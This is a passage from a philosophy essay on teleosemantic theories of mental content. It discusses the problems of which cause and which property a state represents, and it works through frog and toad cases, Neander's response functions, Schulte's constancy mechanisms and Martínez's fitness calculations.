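2. These claims can be true only if natural selection has intentions, as Granny does, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no intentions.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait is useful depends too much on the circumstances.
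5. So it is false that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping.

Sober accepts that natural selection is mindless, but he thinks the argument about laws fails. The pull of gravity on the earth also depends on many things, and there are still laws of gravity. He gives an example from Ronald Fisher's 1930 work on sex ratios. If mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males outnumber females, then there will be selection for producing daughters. This general claim covers what would happen even in populations that have never existed. Sober thinks it is true a priori, so some philosophers would not call it a law. But in that case, claims about what would have happened do not need laws to support them, and step 2 is false.

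He also questions whether a particular cause needs a law of its own. Rain and mud may have caused Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo even if there are no laws about mud. Biologists can also test for selection directly. They can take two genes that always occur together, disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the animals do.

Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied that causation is enough to separate coextensive traits, without any further mechanism. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, summarises their example of coloured moths. If a dark colour helps moths to reproduce, that distinguishes the colour from any trait that merely comes with it. Sober agrees, because he defines selection for a trait as that trait's causing reproductive success.

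Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered their critics in an update for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They said they had never denied that there is a fact about which trait causes success, or that scientists can discover it. They claimed that the *theory* of natural selection cannot distinguish causes from correlates, because selection can only respond to correlations. Critics understandably took them to be making a stronger claim, since Sober quotes a line from the book that natural selection "cannot distinguish between coextensive phenotypic traits".

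The weaker claim is not convincing either. The balls in Sober's toy fall because of their size, even though the toy does not examine them or run experiments on them. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that the toy could equally be described as sorting by colour, and that whether it selects large or small balls depends on what the user wants. Sober grants that we can stipulate which end of the toy counts as winning, but whichever end we choose, where a ball goes depends on its size, not its colour. In nature, nobody has to stipulate what counts as winning, because natural selection is by definition about survival and reproduction.

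They had a better objection to Sober's definition. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then saying that a trait was selected for *because* it caused reproductive success explains nothing. The objection is right about that sentence. But biologists also explain why animals have hearts now by what earlier hearts did, and etiological functions need this kind of explanation, in which a past fact explains a present one.

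The update also concedes that polar bears are white partly because white bears were harder to see, but it counts this as natural history and not as an instance of a general theory. A teleosemanticist can accept that, because functions depend on what particular ancestral traits did, and those facts are available whether or not there are laws of selection. The intensionality of "selection for" does not make it circular to use these facts. A ball can fall because it is small and not because it is green, even when the small balls are exactly the green ones, and nobody concludes from this that "because" describes a mental state.

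The replies to *What Darwin Got Wrong* therefore also answer Fodor's 1990 claim that equally adaptive properties must be equally good candidates for the content. But they only separate causes from non-causes, which is not enough to determine what the frog represents. Block and Kitcher's moths might have survived because they were dark, because they matched the bark, or because birds overlooked them. These explanations can all be true, and a biologist need not choose between them, because a moth's colour, unlike the frog's state, is not supposed to be correct or incorrect. Alex Rosenberg thinks that selection cannot determine what the frog represents, and he concluded that we should give up determinate content and keep Darwin's theory. Anyone who wants to keep both needs a reason to prefer one of the properties that helped to feed the frog.

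## Which cause and which property as two separate problems

A reason to prefer "food" to "small dark moving thing" may not help in choosing between the fly and the light it reflects. In the 1980s philosophers discussed both choices under one heading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske's 1986 discussion of misrepresentation already raised several indeterminacy problems, but he did not separate them. Philosophers separated them between 1989 and 2002, and could then ask which problems each proposal solved.

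### Links in a chain and properties of one thing

A fly passing a frog reflects light, which forms a pattern on the frog's retina. The pattern leads to a brain state that triggers the frog's snap. Horizontal indeterminacy is a theory's failure to determine which link in this causal chain the brain state represents: the fly, the reflected light or the retinal pattern.

The first link, the thing in front of the frog, is at once a dark speck, a fly and a piece of food. Vertical indeterminacy is a theory's failure to determine which property of a single object or situation the state represents.

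These definitions follow Artiga (2020), who credits the distinction to Godfrey-Smith's *Misinformation* (1989). The names "horizontal" and "vertical" entered the later debate separately. Roche and Sober report that Neander used them in her 2017 book, citing Sterelny's 1990 book.

Roche and Sober treat the vertical series as ordered by logical strength, with each description implying the next. "Nourishing fly" implies "fly", and "fly" implies "fly or pellet". The usual candidates in the frog case, such as "fly" and "food", can't be ordered this way, since a poisoned fly is not food and a worm is food but not a fly. Bergman notes that one candidate can be linked to another because it guarantees the other or only because the two tend to occur together. "Fly" and "food" are linked in the second, weaker way. Artiga's wording suits the frog better because it requires only that the properties belong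 to the same situation.

### A lizard and a cell

Two invented cases show that each kind of indeterminacy can occur without the other. In the first, a lizard warms itself on hot stones. Heat from a stone warms the lizard's skin, and the warm skin produces a state that makes the lizard crawl to the stone and lie on it. Heat is the only property of the stone that triggers the state and the only one that benefits the lizard, so the relevant property is clear. But the state could represent the hot stone, the heat travelling through the air or the warmth of the skin. If an experimenter points a heat lamp at the lizard, the state is wrong on the first reading and correct on the other two.

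Suppose a cell feeds on a sugar. When a sugar molecule touches a receptor on the cell's surface, the receptor changes shape, and this change is the signal that makes the cell take the molecule in. Nothing comes between the molecule and the signal, and the molecule's origin doesn't matter to the cell. Yet the receptor responds to the molecule's shape, while the cell lives on the molecule's energy. When a chemist adds an indigestible molecule of the same shape, the signal is correct if it means "molecule of this shape" and wrong if it means "nutrient".

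| Case | Rival links in the causal chain | Rival properties of one thing |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and hot stone | stone, heat in the air, warm skin | none |
| Cell and sugar | none | shape, food value |
| Frog and fly | fly, reflected light, retinal pattern | speck, fly, food |

The frog example raises both problems, which helps explain why philosophers took so long to separate them. Dretske's appeal to conditioning addresses the lizard's problem because it relies on an animal learning many routes to one distant thing. It would not help with the cell, which has no routes to choose between. Millikan's consumer-based theory also does better with the horizontal problem, since it excludes the light on the retina as the content but leaves several properties of the prey as candidates.

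### The antelope gene

In 1995 Karen Neander explained why the vertical problem is so persistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example, an antelope gene that might have spread in the following way.

1. The gene altered the shape of the antelope's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.
2. The altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen.
3. With more oxygen, the antelope could move to higher ground.
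4. Higher ground gave it richer pasture in summer.
5. Better feeding improved its resistance to disease, its vigour in escaping predators and its attractiveness to mates.
6. It was therefore more likely to survive and reproduce.

The effects in steps 2 to 6 all help to explain why selection favoured the altered haemoglobin. Each one helped to bring about the next, so none is a by-product like the heart's thump. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for a complex causal role, and that whole role seems to be its function.

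Fodor's argument started from properties that always occur together, but Neander's does not depend on them. Suppose that 100 antelopes inherited the gene. All 100 took up more oxygen, but only 60 moved to higher ground, 45 of those found richer pasture, and 30 of those left more offspring than they would have without the gene. No two of these properties belong to exactly the same antelopes, so we can tell them apart. But the 30 antelopes that made the gene more common took up more oxygen, climbed, and ate better grass, so telling these properties apart does not show that any of them contributed nothing to the gene's spread.

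The frog's detector also has a series of effects. The fly's darkness and movement matter when the frog's eye picks it out, its position when the tongue strikes, and its chemical composition when the frog digests it. All of these properties contributed to selection, so the series of effects doesn't settle which one the detector represents. It doesn't solve the horizontal problem either, because the light from the fly also contributed at the first stage.

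### Agar's combined content

Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving food. He meant this content to include every property that was causally responsible for the selection, rather than just one.

This content gives a definite result about whether a signal is true. In ordinary cases the result is the same as for "frog food", but the results can differ. If an electrode sets off the signal while an edible worm lies motionless where the tongue will land, the signal is true if it means "frog food" but false if it means "*moving* food".

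The difficulty with Agar's principle is where to stop adding properties to the content. Ancestral frogs also needed prey that was not poisonous and that fitted into their mouths. By the same principle, these properties belong in the content too, as does the property of enhancing the frog's fitness. Artiga objects that such a theory avoids indeterminacy only by assigning contents that are plainly wrong, which Martínez calls the adequacy problem. In an example Artiga borrows from Neander, a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would leave no content indeterminate, but nobody would accept it.

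Agar's content is much less bizarre than that, as Artiga concedes, and philosophers disagree about what the right content is, so it is hard to say how far a theory may depart from it. A more serious worry is that the principle does not limit the content to the prey. The pattern of light on the retina also helped cause the successful snaps. If causal responsibility is enough to make something part of the content, the state should represent the retinal pattern too, and Agar would need a further reason to exclude it.

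### One correct function for each trait

Carolyn Price took nearly the opposite view. In *Determinate functions* (1998) she argued that each trait has a single correct function, which we can identify by following certain principles. Price (2001) then built a theory of content on a theory of functions.

One possible principle of this kind would select the effect that a part produces without the help of other parts. In the antelope, the altered haemoglobin would then have the function of taking up oxygen, because the legs do the climbing and the gut does the digesting. This result is sensible and does not depend on anyone's interests, which is what such principles have to achieve.

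Papineau later used much the same idea for the frog. He distinguished a system's specific function, which it performs by itself, from what it achieves together with other systems. He thought the system that uses the frog's signal has the specific function of catching flying insects, so the signal means "flying insect". Bergman asks why the function is not to catch *non-poisonous* flying insects, since the frog has no other system to make sure its catch is safe. The principle works best when a different organ is responsible for each stage, and helps much less when one organ's success depends on several properties of the same object.

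Berent Enç, who had worked with Dretske at Wisconsin on informational theories of content, replied to Price in 2002. He agreed with her that a teleological theory of content needs determinate functions, but raised problems for her attempt to supply them. According to *Functions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he denied that detection systems have one determinate function. He thought this indeterminacy was harmless for states simpler than beliefs, such as those in the early stages of vision, but not for beliefs and desires, which need more determinacy than functions can give them.

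Artiga is less willing to accept indeterminacy in simple states. He argues that anyone who accepts it in a dragonfly's neurons will probably have to accept it in many human states below the level of conscious thought, even though our best theories in cognitive science seem to treat those states as having definite contents. If he is right, Enç's concession has wider consequences than it appears to.

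Denis Walsh, in the same volume as Enç, thought that philosophers had misunderstood why biologists ascribe functions. He drew on Amundson and Lauder, who argue that most biologists do so to explain how a trait's effects contribute to the important activities of a larger system. That purpose does not require one correct answer about a trait's function. Walsh's point makes it doubtful that biology will supply a rule like Price's, but one is still needed if content depends on functions of this kind.

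### Two functions and two bearers of content

In 1997 Mark Rowlands suggested that the candidate contents appear to compete only because philosophers ascribe them all to the same thing. He distinguished an evolved mechanism's algorithmic function, which determines what the mechanism represents, from its organismic function, which determines what the whole animal represents. In the frog's case, the detector could represent a small dark moving thing while the frog represents food. The frog would then misrepresent a passing pellet as food, even though its detector represented the pellet correctly.

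This arrangement is familiar from airports, where a metal detector may correctly register metal while the guard wrongly concludes that a passenger is carrying a knife. Rowlands's proposal also improves on Goode and Griffiths's suggestion that the neuroanatomist and the ecologist describe the frog at different levels. On his view, there are two contents because two things have content, regardless of what interests a biologist.

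But at the airport, the machine's signal and the guard's belief are separate states. The philosophers' frog has a single state, which the detector produces and which triggers the tongue. There is no other obvious candidate for the frog's own representation of food. If this one state fills both roles, it is correct as the detector's signal but mistaken as the frog's representation.

There may also be more than two bearers. Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, concludes that biological states simpler than beliefs and desires have contents only relative to a system, and that a state's content varies with the system we consider it part of. The frog's state is part of a visual pathway, a prey-catching system that includes the tongue, and the whole frog. Rowlands would have to explain why only the mechanism and the organism count as bearers.

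Even if the detector and the frog are the only two bearers of content, each has rival candidate contents. The detector responds to small dark moving things by responding to patterns of light, and the frog benefits from flies only if they are wholesome. Assigning low contents to the detector and high contents to the frog therefore does not determine which low content or which high content is the right one.

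### The input problem and the output problem

Theories that base content on what sets off a state face what Price called the input problem. Their contents tend to move closer to the nerve endings, from the fly's appearance to the light and then to the retina. Theories that base content on what benefits the animal face the corresponding output problem. Their contents tend to move from "food" to "food that is not poisoned", then to "food with no predator nearby", and finally to "good for the animal". Rowlands called the two kinds of theory stimulus-based and benefit-based, while Neander called them low church and high church.

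Martínez explains why selection does not settle where the content lies between these extremes. He imagines a creature, Democritus, with a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near. Democritus then grabs the thing and eats it. Most orange round things in his surroundings are peaches, which are good for him.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the mechanism switches on 20 times. On 14 occasions the object is a wholesome peach, which adds 10 points of fitness. Twice it is a poisoned peach, which subtracts 20 points, and four times it is something else, which subtracts 5. We can describe these 20 meals in three ways.

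| What the "on" state means | Times correct | Average gain when correct | Times wrong | Average loss when wrong | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange round thing | 20 | 4 | 0 | none | 80 |
| Peach | 16 | 6.25 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| Wholesome peach | 14 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 80 |

The total is 80 points on every description, because Democritus ate the same things in each case. Changing the content only moves some meals, and their points, from the "correct" column to the "wrong" column. Selection depends on the total, so it cannot favour one description over another.

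The other columns show what attracts theorists to each end. "Orange round thing" makes the state correct most often, while "wholesome peach" makes a correct state most valuable. Both are reasonable goals for a representation, but maximizing either leads to trouble. The mechanism's switching on may correlate even more reliably with a state of the nerve cells just before the mechanism than with an orange round thing, and a wholesome peach is worth more with no predator beside it. A theory that settles on one extreme faces the adequacy problem, while a theory that cannot identify a single extreme leaves its contents indeterminate.

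Martínez regards all these difficulties as one underlying problem. He is right about the arithmetic, since the total is the same whether we redescribe the peach or replace it with the light it reflects. Separating the horizontal problem from the vertical one is still useful, because the input problem includes part of each. Going from "food" to "small dark moving thing" picks out a different property of the same fly, whereas going on to the retinal pattern picks out a different cause.

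A theorist can therefore accept the first move and resist the second. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neander's approach is that the system producing the frog's signal is supposed to respond to the visual features of bugs, which gives a content like "this is a small dark moving thing". This immediately rules out poison and predators, because the frog's eye cannot respond to them. The light from the fly is harder to rule out, since the eye responds to the fly only by responding to the light.

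## Content as what perception was selected to respond to, from 1995

Karen Neander agreed with Millikan that past selection gives a perceptual state its content, but she looked for that content among the state's causes, not among the things that make it useful. Her 1995 antelope example showed that selection favours a trait for a whole series of effects. Over the next two decades she developed a theory that takes one stage of such a series as the content, which she set out in full in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). On this theory, a perceptual state represents what the system producing it has the function of responding to. For a hunting toad, that is an object's size, shape and motion.

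### Functions that include a cause

Millikan had argued in 1989 that no state can have the function of having come about in response to something, because a function is something that a trait brings about. In 1998 Papineau complained that Neander was starting "at the wrong end". Nicholas Shea supported the objection in 2007 by arguing that selection acts only on a trait's effects, regardless of how the trait produces them.

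Neander (2013) replied in a chapter of *Millikan and Her Critics* by defending what she calls response functions. A system has a response function if its function is to respond to one thing by doing another. In her sense, a system responds to something if that thing causes it to act. Her main example is the pineal gland, which secretes melatonin, a hormone that makes people sleepy. She compares three possible mechanisms. One secretes melatonin when the light dims, another when the light brightens, and the third more or less at random.

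Suppose, using invented numbers, that nights last 8 hours and each mechanism makes its owner sleepy for 8 hours in every 24. With the first mechanism, all 8 of those hours fall at night. With the second, none do, and with the third, about 2 hours 40 minutes do on average. All three produce the same amount of the same hormone and differ only in what triggers them. For an animal that sees badly in the dark, that difference affects survival, so selection can favour the first mechanism over the others. The gland therefore has the function of secreting melatonin *in response to dimming light*. Similarly, the pancreas has the function of secreting insulin in response to raised blood glucose.

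Neander grants Shea that selection cannot distinguish between mechanisms that serve an animal equally well. If random secretion had helped our ancestors just as much, the gland would have no response function. But it often matters a good deal when a mechanism acts.

Millikan had described response functions herself. Martínez points out in a review of *A Mark of the Mental* that Millikan's 1984 book discusses the device that changes a chameleon's skin, whose function is to match the colour of whatever the animal is sitting on. Artiga raised the point in 2015, and Neander conceded it in a footnote. The two sides therefore agree that response functions exist but disagree about whether they determine content.

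Martínez doubts that a response function in the producer gives the product a function of carrying information. A gland may have the function of secreting melatonin at night, but the melatonin's own function is to cause sleepiness, not to carry information about the time of day. Neander can reply that a state's informational function, as she uses the term, is just the response function of the system that produces it. Melatonin then has an informational function too, though few people would say that it represents dusk. Her theory avoids the conclusion that it does only because the theory is restricted to sensory and perceptual representations, so she needs an account of which states those are. She suggests, roughly, that they belong to systems that evolved to mirror the outside world.

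### Two conditions on content

Suppose a perceptual system S produces states of type R. Let C be a candidate content, and N something nearer to S in the causal chain from C to R. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander holds that R has the content C rather than N if it meets two conditions.

1. Selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to Cs.
2. If selection also favoured S for producing Rs in response to Ns, it did so because responding to Ns was a means of responding to Cs, and not the reverse.

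Her 2017 book makes the first condition stricter by requiring that S have the function of responding to Cs "in virtue of their C-ness". Balthazar describes her test for this in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. Suppose an object that is both F and G sets off an R. It does so in virtue of being F rather than G if an object that was F but not G would still have set off the R, and an object that was G but not F would not have.

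We can apply the test to the T5(2) cells, whose firing helps to make a toad turn and snap. The cells fire when a worm crawls past. The worm is food, and it is also small, elongated and moving along its long axis. A cardboard strip with the same shape and motion is not food but triggers the cells just as well. A freshly killed worm dragged sideways past the toad would still be food, but judging by the toad experiments, the cells would hardly fire. So the cells respond to the worm because of its size, shape and motion, not because it is food.

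The first condition concerns ancestral toads, but it gives the same result. Selection can favour a sensitivity only if some animals have it. No toad's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured toads' visual systems for responding to them. The food value of worms explains why responding to worm-shaped things was advantageous, but Neander treats this as a fact about evolutionary history, not part of the content. The same reasoning excludes infections and nearby crows. It also excludes the snorf, since red triggers the kimu's brain state.

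The second condition excludes patterns of light from the content. Selection favoured the toad's visual system for responding to certain patterns of light as well as to certain objects, but the system responds to the objects *by* responding to the light, not the other way round. Responding to the light was therefore the means, and the content is roughly "a small elongated thing is moving along its long axis here".

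Neander applies the second condition only to candidates that have already met the first. Food has not, so the reasoning does not extend outward from shape to food, even though responding to shape was in turn a means of getting food.

Neander also uses the first condition against the candidate content "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, say 2040, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every green thing that has helped shape our visual systems was also grue, so one could ask why a state means "green" and not "grue". Neander answers that a system that responded to grue as such would have to be ready to change its responses in 2040, and our visual systems have no mechanism for tracking the date.

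### How a toad can be wrong

On this theory, a toad that snaps at a cardboard worm has not made a mistake. Some early writers on teleosemantics assumed that content of this kind would make misrepresentation impossible.

On this view, perception can still misrepresent. A toad with damage to its thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand and even at its own limbs. A hand is neither small nor worm-shaped, so the toad's state is false. The state is also false when an electrode triggers it with nothing there. Even a healthy toad can be wrong. If a lens made a distant snake look like a nearby worm, the toad might well snap, although its eyes and brain were working as they should. For people, the Encyclopedia's entry lists red-green colour blindness, illusions of colour contrast and unusual viewing conditions as cases in which a state that means "red" could be false.

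Critics can still object that too little counts as error. The toad with a mouthful of cardboard certainly looks fooled. Neander can reply that this impression comes from everyday psychology, and that scientists who study toad vision don't need to preserve it. That reply is harder to give when the impression concerns our own experience.

Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, raise the case of reliable misrepresentation, in which a system that is working properly regularly produces a state that represents one thing in response to something else. They think colour vision may be an example. A ripe tomato seems to have a simple quality, redness, spread over its skin, but the visual system responds to the skin's tendency to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. If colour experience represents the simple quality, and tomatoes don't have it, then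 the experience is always mistaken, even if it is useful.

Neander's theory rules out the possibility that all human colour experience is an illusion, because it holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to. She suggested that if there are no colours as we ordinarily conceive them, colour states represent "kolors", the properties that our visual systems do have the function of responding to. Mendelovici and Bourget object to this in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* (2020), but their objection depends on a disputed description of what colours look like. Even so, it is a little surprising that a theory about toads and worms should settle whether human colour experience is an illusion.

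### Explaining how toads see and why snapping pays

Neander also defends her description of the toad without relying on her theory. She asks which content makes the best sense of how neuroscientists explain vision, and proposes two principles. A perceptual state must normally be sensitive to what it represents, and later processing must be able to extract the content of a visual state from the retina's signals.

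Ewert's explanation of prey-catching fits these principles well. If the T5(2) cells represent size, shape and motion, we can explain how inhibition from the thalamus makes them sensitive to an object's width, and why a toad that has lost this inhibition chases large objects. If the cells represent food, the circuit should include a step that works out whether an object is nourishing, but it has no such step.

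Her book also makes a more general argument. Cognitive scientists often work out how a healthy brain does something by studying people who can no longer do it, which requires some idea of what the parts of the brain are supposed to do. They also describe those parts as processing information. Neander concludes that these scientists already rely on functions of carrying information, and her theory says content consists in such functions. Mendelovici and Bourget object that even if brains have these functions, having them might not be enough for content, and some contents might arise in another way. They add that the book begins with experiences such as tasting coffee and then mostly discusses unconscious states.

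Defenders of "food" can answer that the toad's behaviour needs explaining as well as its vision. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, lists three things that philosophers expect of content: it should allow for error, make the resulting behaviour fitting, and be something the state carries information about. A content about size, shape and motion meets the information requirement very well but the behaviour requirement less well, because swallowing food makes obvious sense and swallowing a small elongated object does not. Someone who chooses tomatoes by colour picks the red ones because she believes that red tomatoes are ripe, but the toad presumably has no belief that connects the shape of worms with food.

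A toad kept in a laboratory where every worm is made of cardboard would turn and snap all day and get thinner. Someone who thinks the toad's visual state represents food says that the state is false every time. Neander says that it is true every time, but that worm-shaped things in this laboratory do not nourish toads. Both accounts predict the same snaps and explain the same weight loss, so the success of snapping in the wild does not require us to include food in the content. The explanation must still mention food, but Neander includes it in the description of the toad's surroundings.

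On Neander's account, representing things correctly need not help an animal, since the toad in the laboratory does so all day and still starves. This is a real problem if ascribing content is meant to explain why true states tend to help the animals that have them. It matters much less if ascribing content is meant to explain how the eye and brain sort one object from another. Neander accepts that the content "food" may suit other purposes, such as making sense of animals in everyday terms, but denies that it belongs in an explanation of how toads see.

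### Potassium, bugs and light

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, accepts most of this but argues that Neander's theory does not explain why perception represents outside objects rather than light or images on the retina. Garson describes Schulte's main counterexample in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* Suppose that an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The toad's visual system responds to potassium by responding to red, and not the reverse. Neander's second condition therefore moves the content from the light past the red surface to the potassium inside, although she wanted the content of perception to stop at visible surfaces.

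Worms do not raise this problem because their food value does not cause their shape, whereas the insect's potassium causes its colour. Neander might appeal to her test, which seems to favour red. An insect painted red would set off the toad's cells without any potassium, while a pale insect full of potassium would not. However, the same reasoning would favour light over the insect's surface, since the right pattern of light would set off the cells without any insect, while an insect in total darkness would not. To avoid that, she has to apply the test only to rival properties of a single cause, not to successive causes. But potassium is both a property of the insect and an earlier cause of its colour, so it is unclear whether the test applies.

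Martínez finds a similar difficulty in how people ordinarily talk about causes, which varies with context. Lettvin and colleagues wrote of "a system for detecting an accessible bug", and in many conversations it would be natural to say that a frog responds to bugs by responding to how they look. If that is true, the second condition makes the content "bug".

He also argues that the toad's powers of discrimination favour the nearer causes. His argument uses a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Suppose that a bug affects the toad's cells only by way of the light that it reflects. Then

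I(cells; light) ≥ I(cells; bug)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a worm and a twig sent exactly the same light to the eye, the cells could not tell them apart, however well they distinguished one pattern of light from another. The theorem does not refute Neander's second condition, which concerns means and ends and not amounts of information. She also defines information differently, so that one event carries information about another simply if the second caused the first. But Martínez shows that she cannot defend distal contents by pointing to what the cells discriminate best, as she sometimes seems to do.

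### Schulte's appeal to perceptual constancy

A tennis ball looks much the same size as it flies toward us, although its image on the retina grows rapidly. Psychologists call this size constancy, and they use the term "constancy mechanism" for a process that keeps a perceptual state steady in this way. Schulte keeps Neander's idea that content depends on response functions but replaces her second condition with three requirements.

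1. A constancy mechanism must produce the state.
2. Of the causes that operated on the past occasions that gave the system its function, the state represents the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive.
3. If several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate of them.

Toads have size constancy. Their T5(2) cells respond to an object 1 cm high whether it fills 2° of the toad's view, from about 29 cm away, or 32°, from less than 2 cm away. No single retinal pattern was present every time such an object set off the cells, but the object was. The second requirement excludes the claim that the cells represent "this pattern *or* that pattern *or* that one", because the list is so disjunctive. In the insect case, neither red nor potassium is disjunctive, so the third requirement selects red, the nearer cause.

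Garson points out that a constancy mechanism is only one way of connecting many different stimuli to a single state, which is all that Dretske required in 1986, and he finds no argument for Schulte's narrower requirement. He considers the rule about naturalness ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to avoid an unwanted result. He also thinks that the choice between red and potassium has nothing to do with distance, because both are properties of the same insect.

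Garson prefers Dretske's appeal to learning and improves it. A kangaroo rat that can already recognise rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn to recognise them by smell. Loewer had objected that each animal learns only a finite list of such signs before it dies. Garson replies that content depends on function, and that the function of a mechanism shared by the whole species is to respond to whatever signs each rat learns, not to one rat's list.

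That is a good reply to Loewer, but it helps only with animals whose learning can change the relevant state. The toad's innate preference for worm shapes seems unaffected by its learning, and size constancy could give even an innate state a distal content. Schulte's theory does not cover everything that Dretske's does, but this is not a serious fault because Schulte restricted it to perceptual states. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) defends the theory and argues that Garson's criticisms fail.

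Balthazar raises a more serious difficulty by looking at how constancy mechanisms work. Suppose two surfaces fill a viewer's field of view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light falling on it, while surface B is grey and reflects half. The light reaching the eye from each surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the proportion it reflects. Suppose also that the viewer's visual system follows a simple rule vision scientists once proposed, that the brightest region always looks white.

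| Time | Light falling on A | Light falling on B | Light from A | Light from B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Third | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B |

The lighting dims by half between the first and second times, but A still looks white, so the viewer has colour constancy. At the third time the lighting is uneven, and the rule produces an illusion. The amount of light coming from A differs between the first two times, as Schulte's argument requires, but at both times A sends the eye more light than anything else in view. Being the brightest region is a property of the light, and it is present whenever the system correctly produces its "white" state, so the system seems to have the function of responding to this property as well as to the white surface. Real constancy mechanisms are far more complicated, but Balthazar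 argues that many of them also rely on some steady relation within the light.

Schulte could answer that being white is a more natural property than being the brightest region in view. Balthazar doubts this, because whether a surface absorbs light of a given energy often depends on the gap between the energy its electrons have and the energies they could move to, and that gap is also a relation. If we instead treat whiteness as the surface's general tendency to reflect light, it has many physical bases, which makes it look disjunctive.

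Neander's condition handles this example better than Schulte's requirements, because the visual system responds to the brightest region as a means of responding to white surfaces, not the reverse. Her condition fails in the opposite direction in the potassium example, because nothing in it limits content to the surface. Schulte's immediacy rule would exclude the potassium, but on its own it would also exclude the surface and select the light. Combining the two might work, but someone would first have to explain, without assuming what perception represents, why content should stop at the surface.

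### From shades of blue to beliefs

People can see a shade of blue that neither they nor their ancestors have seen before. Selection cannot have favoured the visual system for responding to that shade, so the first condition gives the experience no content. Neander's book therefore adds that selection can favour a system for producing a range of states whose similarities and differences mirror those among a range of properties. The new shade's place among the other shades then determines what the experience of it represents.

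Mendelovici and Bourget reply that a state's place in an order may not be specific enough to determine what the state represents. They imagine a system with five states that represent acceleration. In the past, the first state occurred with no acceleration, the second with anything up to 1 m/s², and the fifth with anything above 5 m/s². The third and fourth never occurred. The third might mean "1 to 2" and the fourth "2 to 5", or the third might mean "1 to 4" and the fourth "4 to 5". Both assignments preserve the order. Neander cannot simply require equal steps, because she allows the states to mirror the properties with some distortion.

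The theory is further from explaining beliefs. Neander set out to explain only simple perceptual contents, and she assumed that most other contents derive from them. Tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about it, so a thought about tomorrow must get its content in some other way. Martínez noted that by 2013 Neander had not indicated how the theory would extend to human beliefs. In her 2017 book, Neander also does not try to explain thoughts, beliefs or desires.

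It is difficult to explain how we could build complex concepts out of simple perceptual ones. If the concept of water consisted of "clear", "liquid" and "tasteless", it would apply equally to XYZ, Hilary Putnam's imaginary liquid that looks and tastes the same as water but is something else. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued in 1992 that anyone who thinks concepts are built this way must either distinguish the connections that define a concept from mere beliefs about the thing, or allow that each concept's meaning depends on all the others. They thought neither option would work. Some psychologists nevertheless think that children must somehow get from simple concepts to sophisticated ones. Millikan's theory accounts for "water" more directly, because a hidden property can affect whether someone's action succeeds without affecting their senses.

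## Content built from relations among the candidates, 2007 to 2020

Millikan and Neander both try to eliminate all but one of the candidate contents. Martínez argued in 2013 that we should instead construct the content from all of them, and Artiga adapted this idea in 2020. Nicholas Shea developed a different approach in 2007 and again in 2018, which combines what a signal correlates with and what the animal achieves by using it.

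### Equal fitness under two descriptions

The imaginary creature Democritus gained the same number of points however we described his meals. Martínez explains why this is true of detectors in general. He starts with an indication profile, which records how a detector behaves when some property F is present and when it is absent. It contains four probabilities: of a hit (the detector is on and F is present), a miss (off, F present), a false alarm (on, F absent) and a correct rejection (off, F absent). A fitness matrix gives the average value of each of these outcomes to the animal. Together they determine the detector's fitness contribution:

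FC = P(F) × [P(on | F) × w(on | F) + P(off | F) × w(off | F)] + P(not F) × [P(on | not F) × w(on | not F) + P(off | not F) × w(off | not F)]

Here w stands for the values in the fitness matrix.

Suppose we watch a frog for 200 moments. A speck passes in 100 of them, and the frog's detector fires at every speck and at nothing else. Of the specks, 80 are flies, worth 5 points each. The other 20 are debris, and the frog loses 1 point for each wasted snap. It gains and loses nothing in the remaining 100 moments.

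| | As a fly detector | As a speck detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of firing when F is present | 80/80 = 1 | 100/100 = 1 |
| Chance of firing when F is absent | 20/120 = 0.17 | 0/100 = 0 |
| Average value of a hit | 5 | 3.8 |
| Average value of a false alarm | −1 | none occur |
| Total | 80 × 5 − 20 × 1 = 380 | 100 × 3.8 = 380 |

A hit on a speck is worth 3.8 points on average because four in five specks are flies (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1). Over the 200 moments, the formula gives 1.9 points per moment in both columns.

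The model is crude, as Martínez admits. It assumes, for example, that fitness values add up and that every miss reduces fitness by the same amount. A more realistic model would change the totals, but they would still match. Fitness alone therefore cannot determine the content, though most teleosemantic theories also use something else, such as a consumer's needs or a producer's sensitivities.

### Natural kinds as contents

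A detector like this can spread only if something the animal can detect keeps occurring together with something it can use. In Democritus's surroundings, orange round things were usually nutritious because peach trees produce more peach trees. Martínez points out that critics of teleosemantics rely on these facts too, since they must say that the orange round things were mostly peaches to argue that a state could mean either "orange round thing" or "peach". He therefore treats the facts as accepted by both sides and tries to derive the content from them.

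He uses Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds for this. A homeostatic property cluster is a group of properties that often occur together, either because having some of them makes the others more likely or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. The properties need not always occur together, so an unripe peach can be green and still be a peach.

Boyd also required a cluster to matter for the purposes of some science. Martínez can't use this requirement, because a scientist's purposes already have content. He instead requires the clustering to help explain why selection favoured the detector. A three-step procedure then determines the content.

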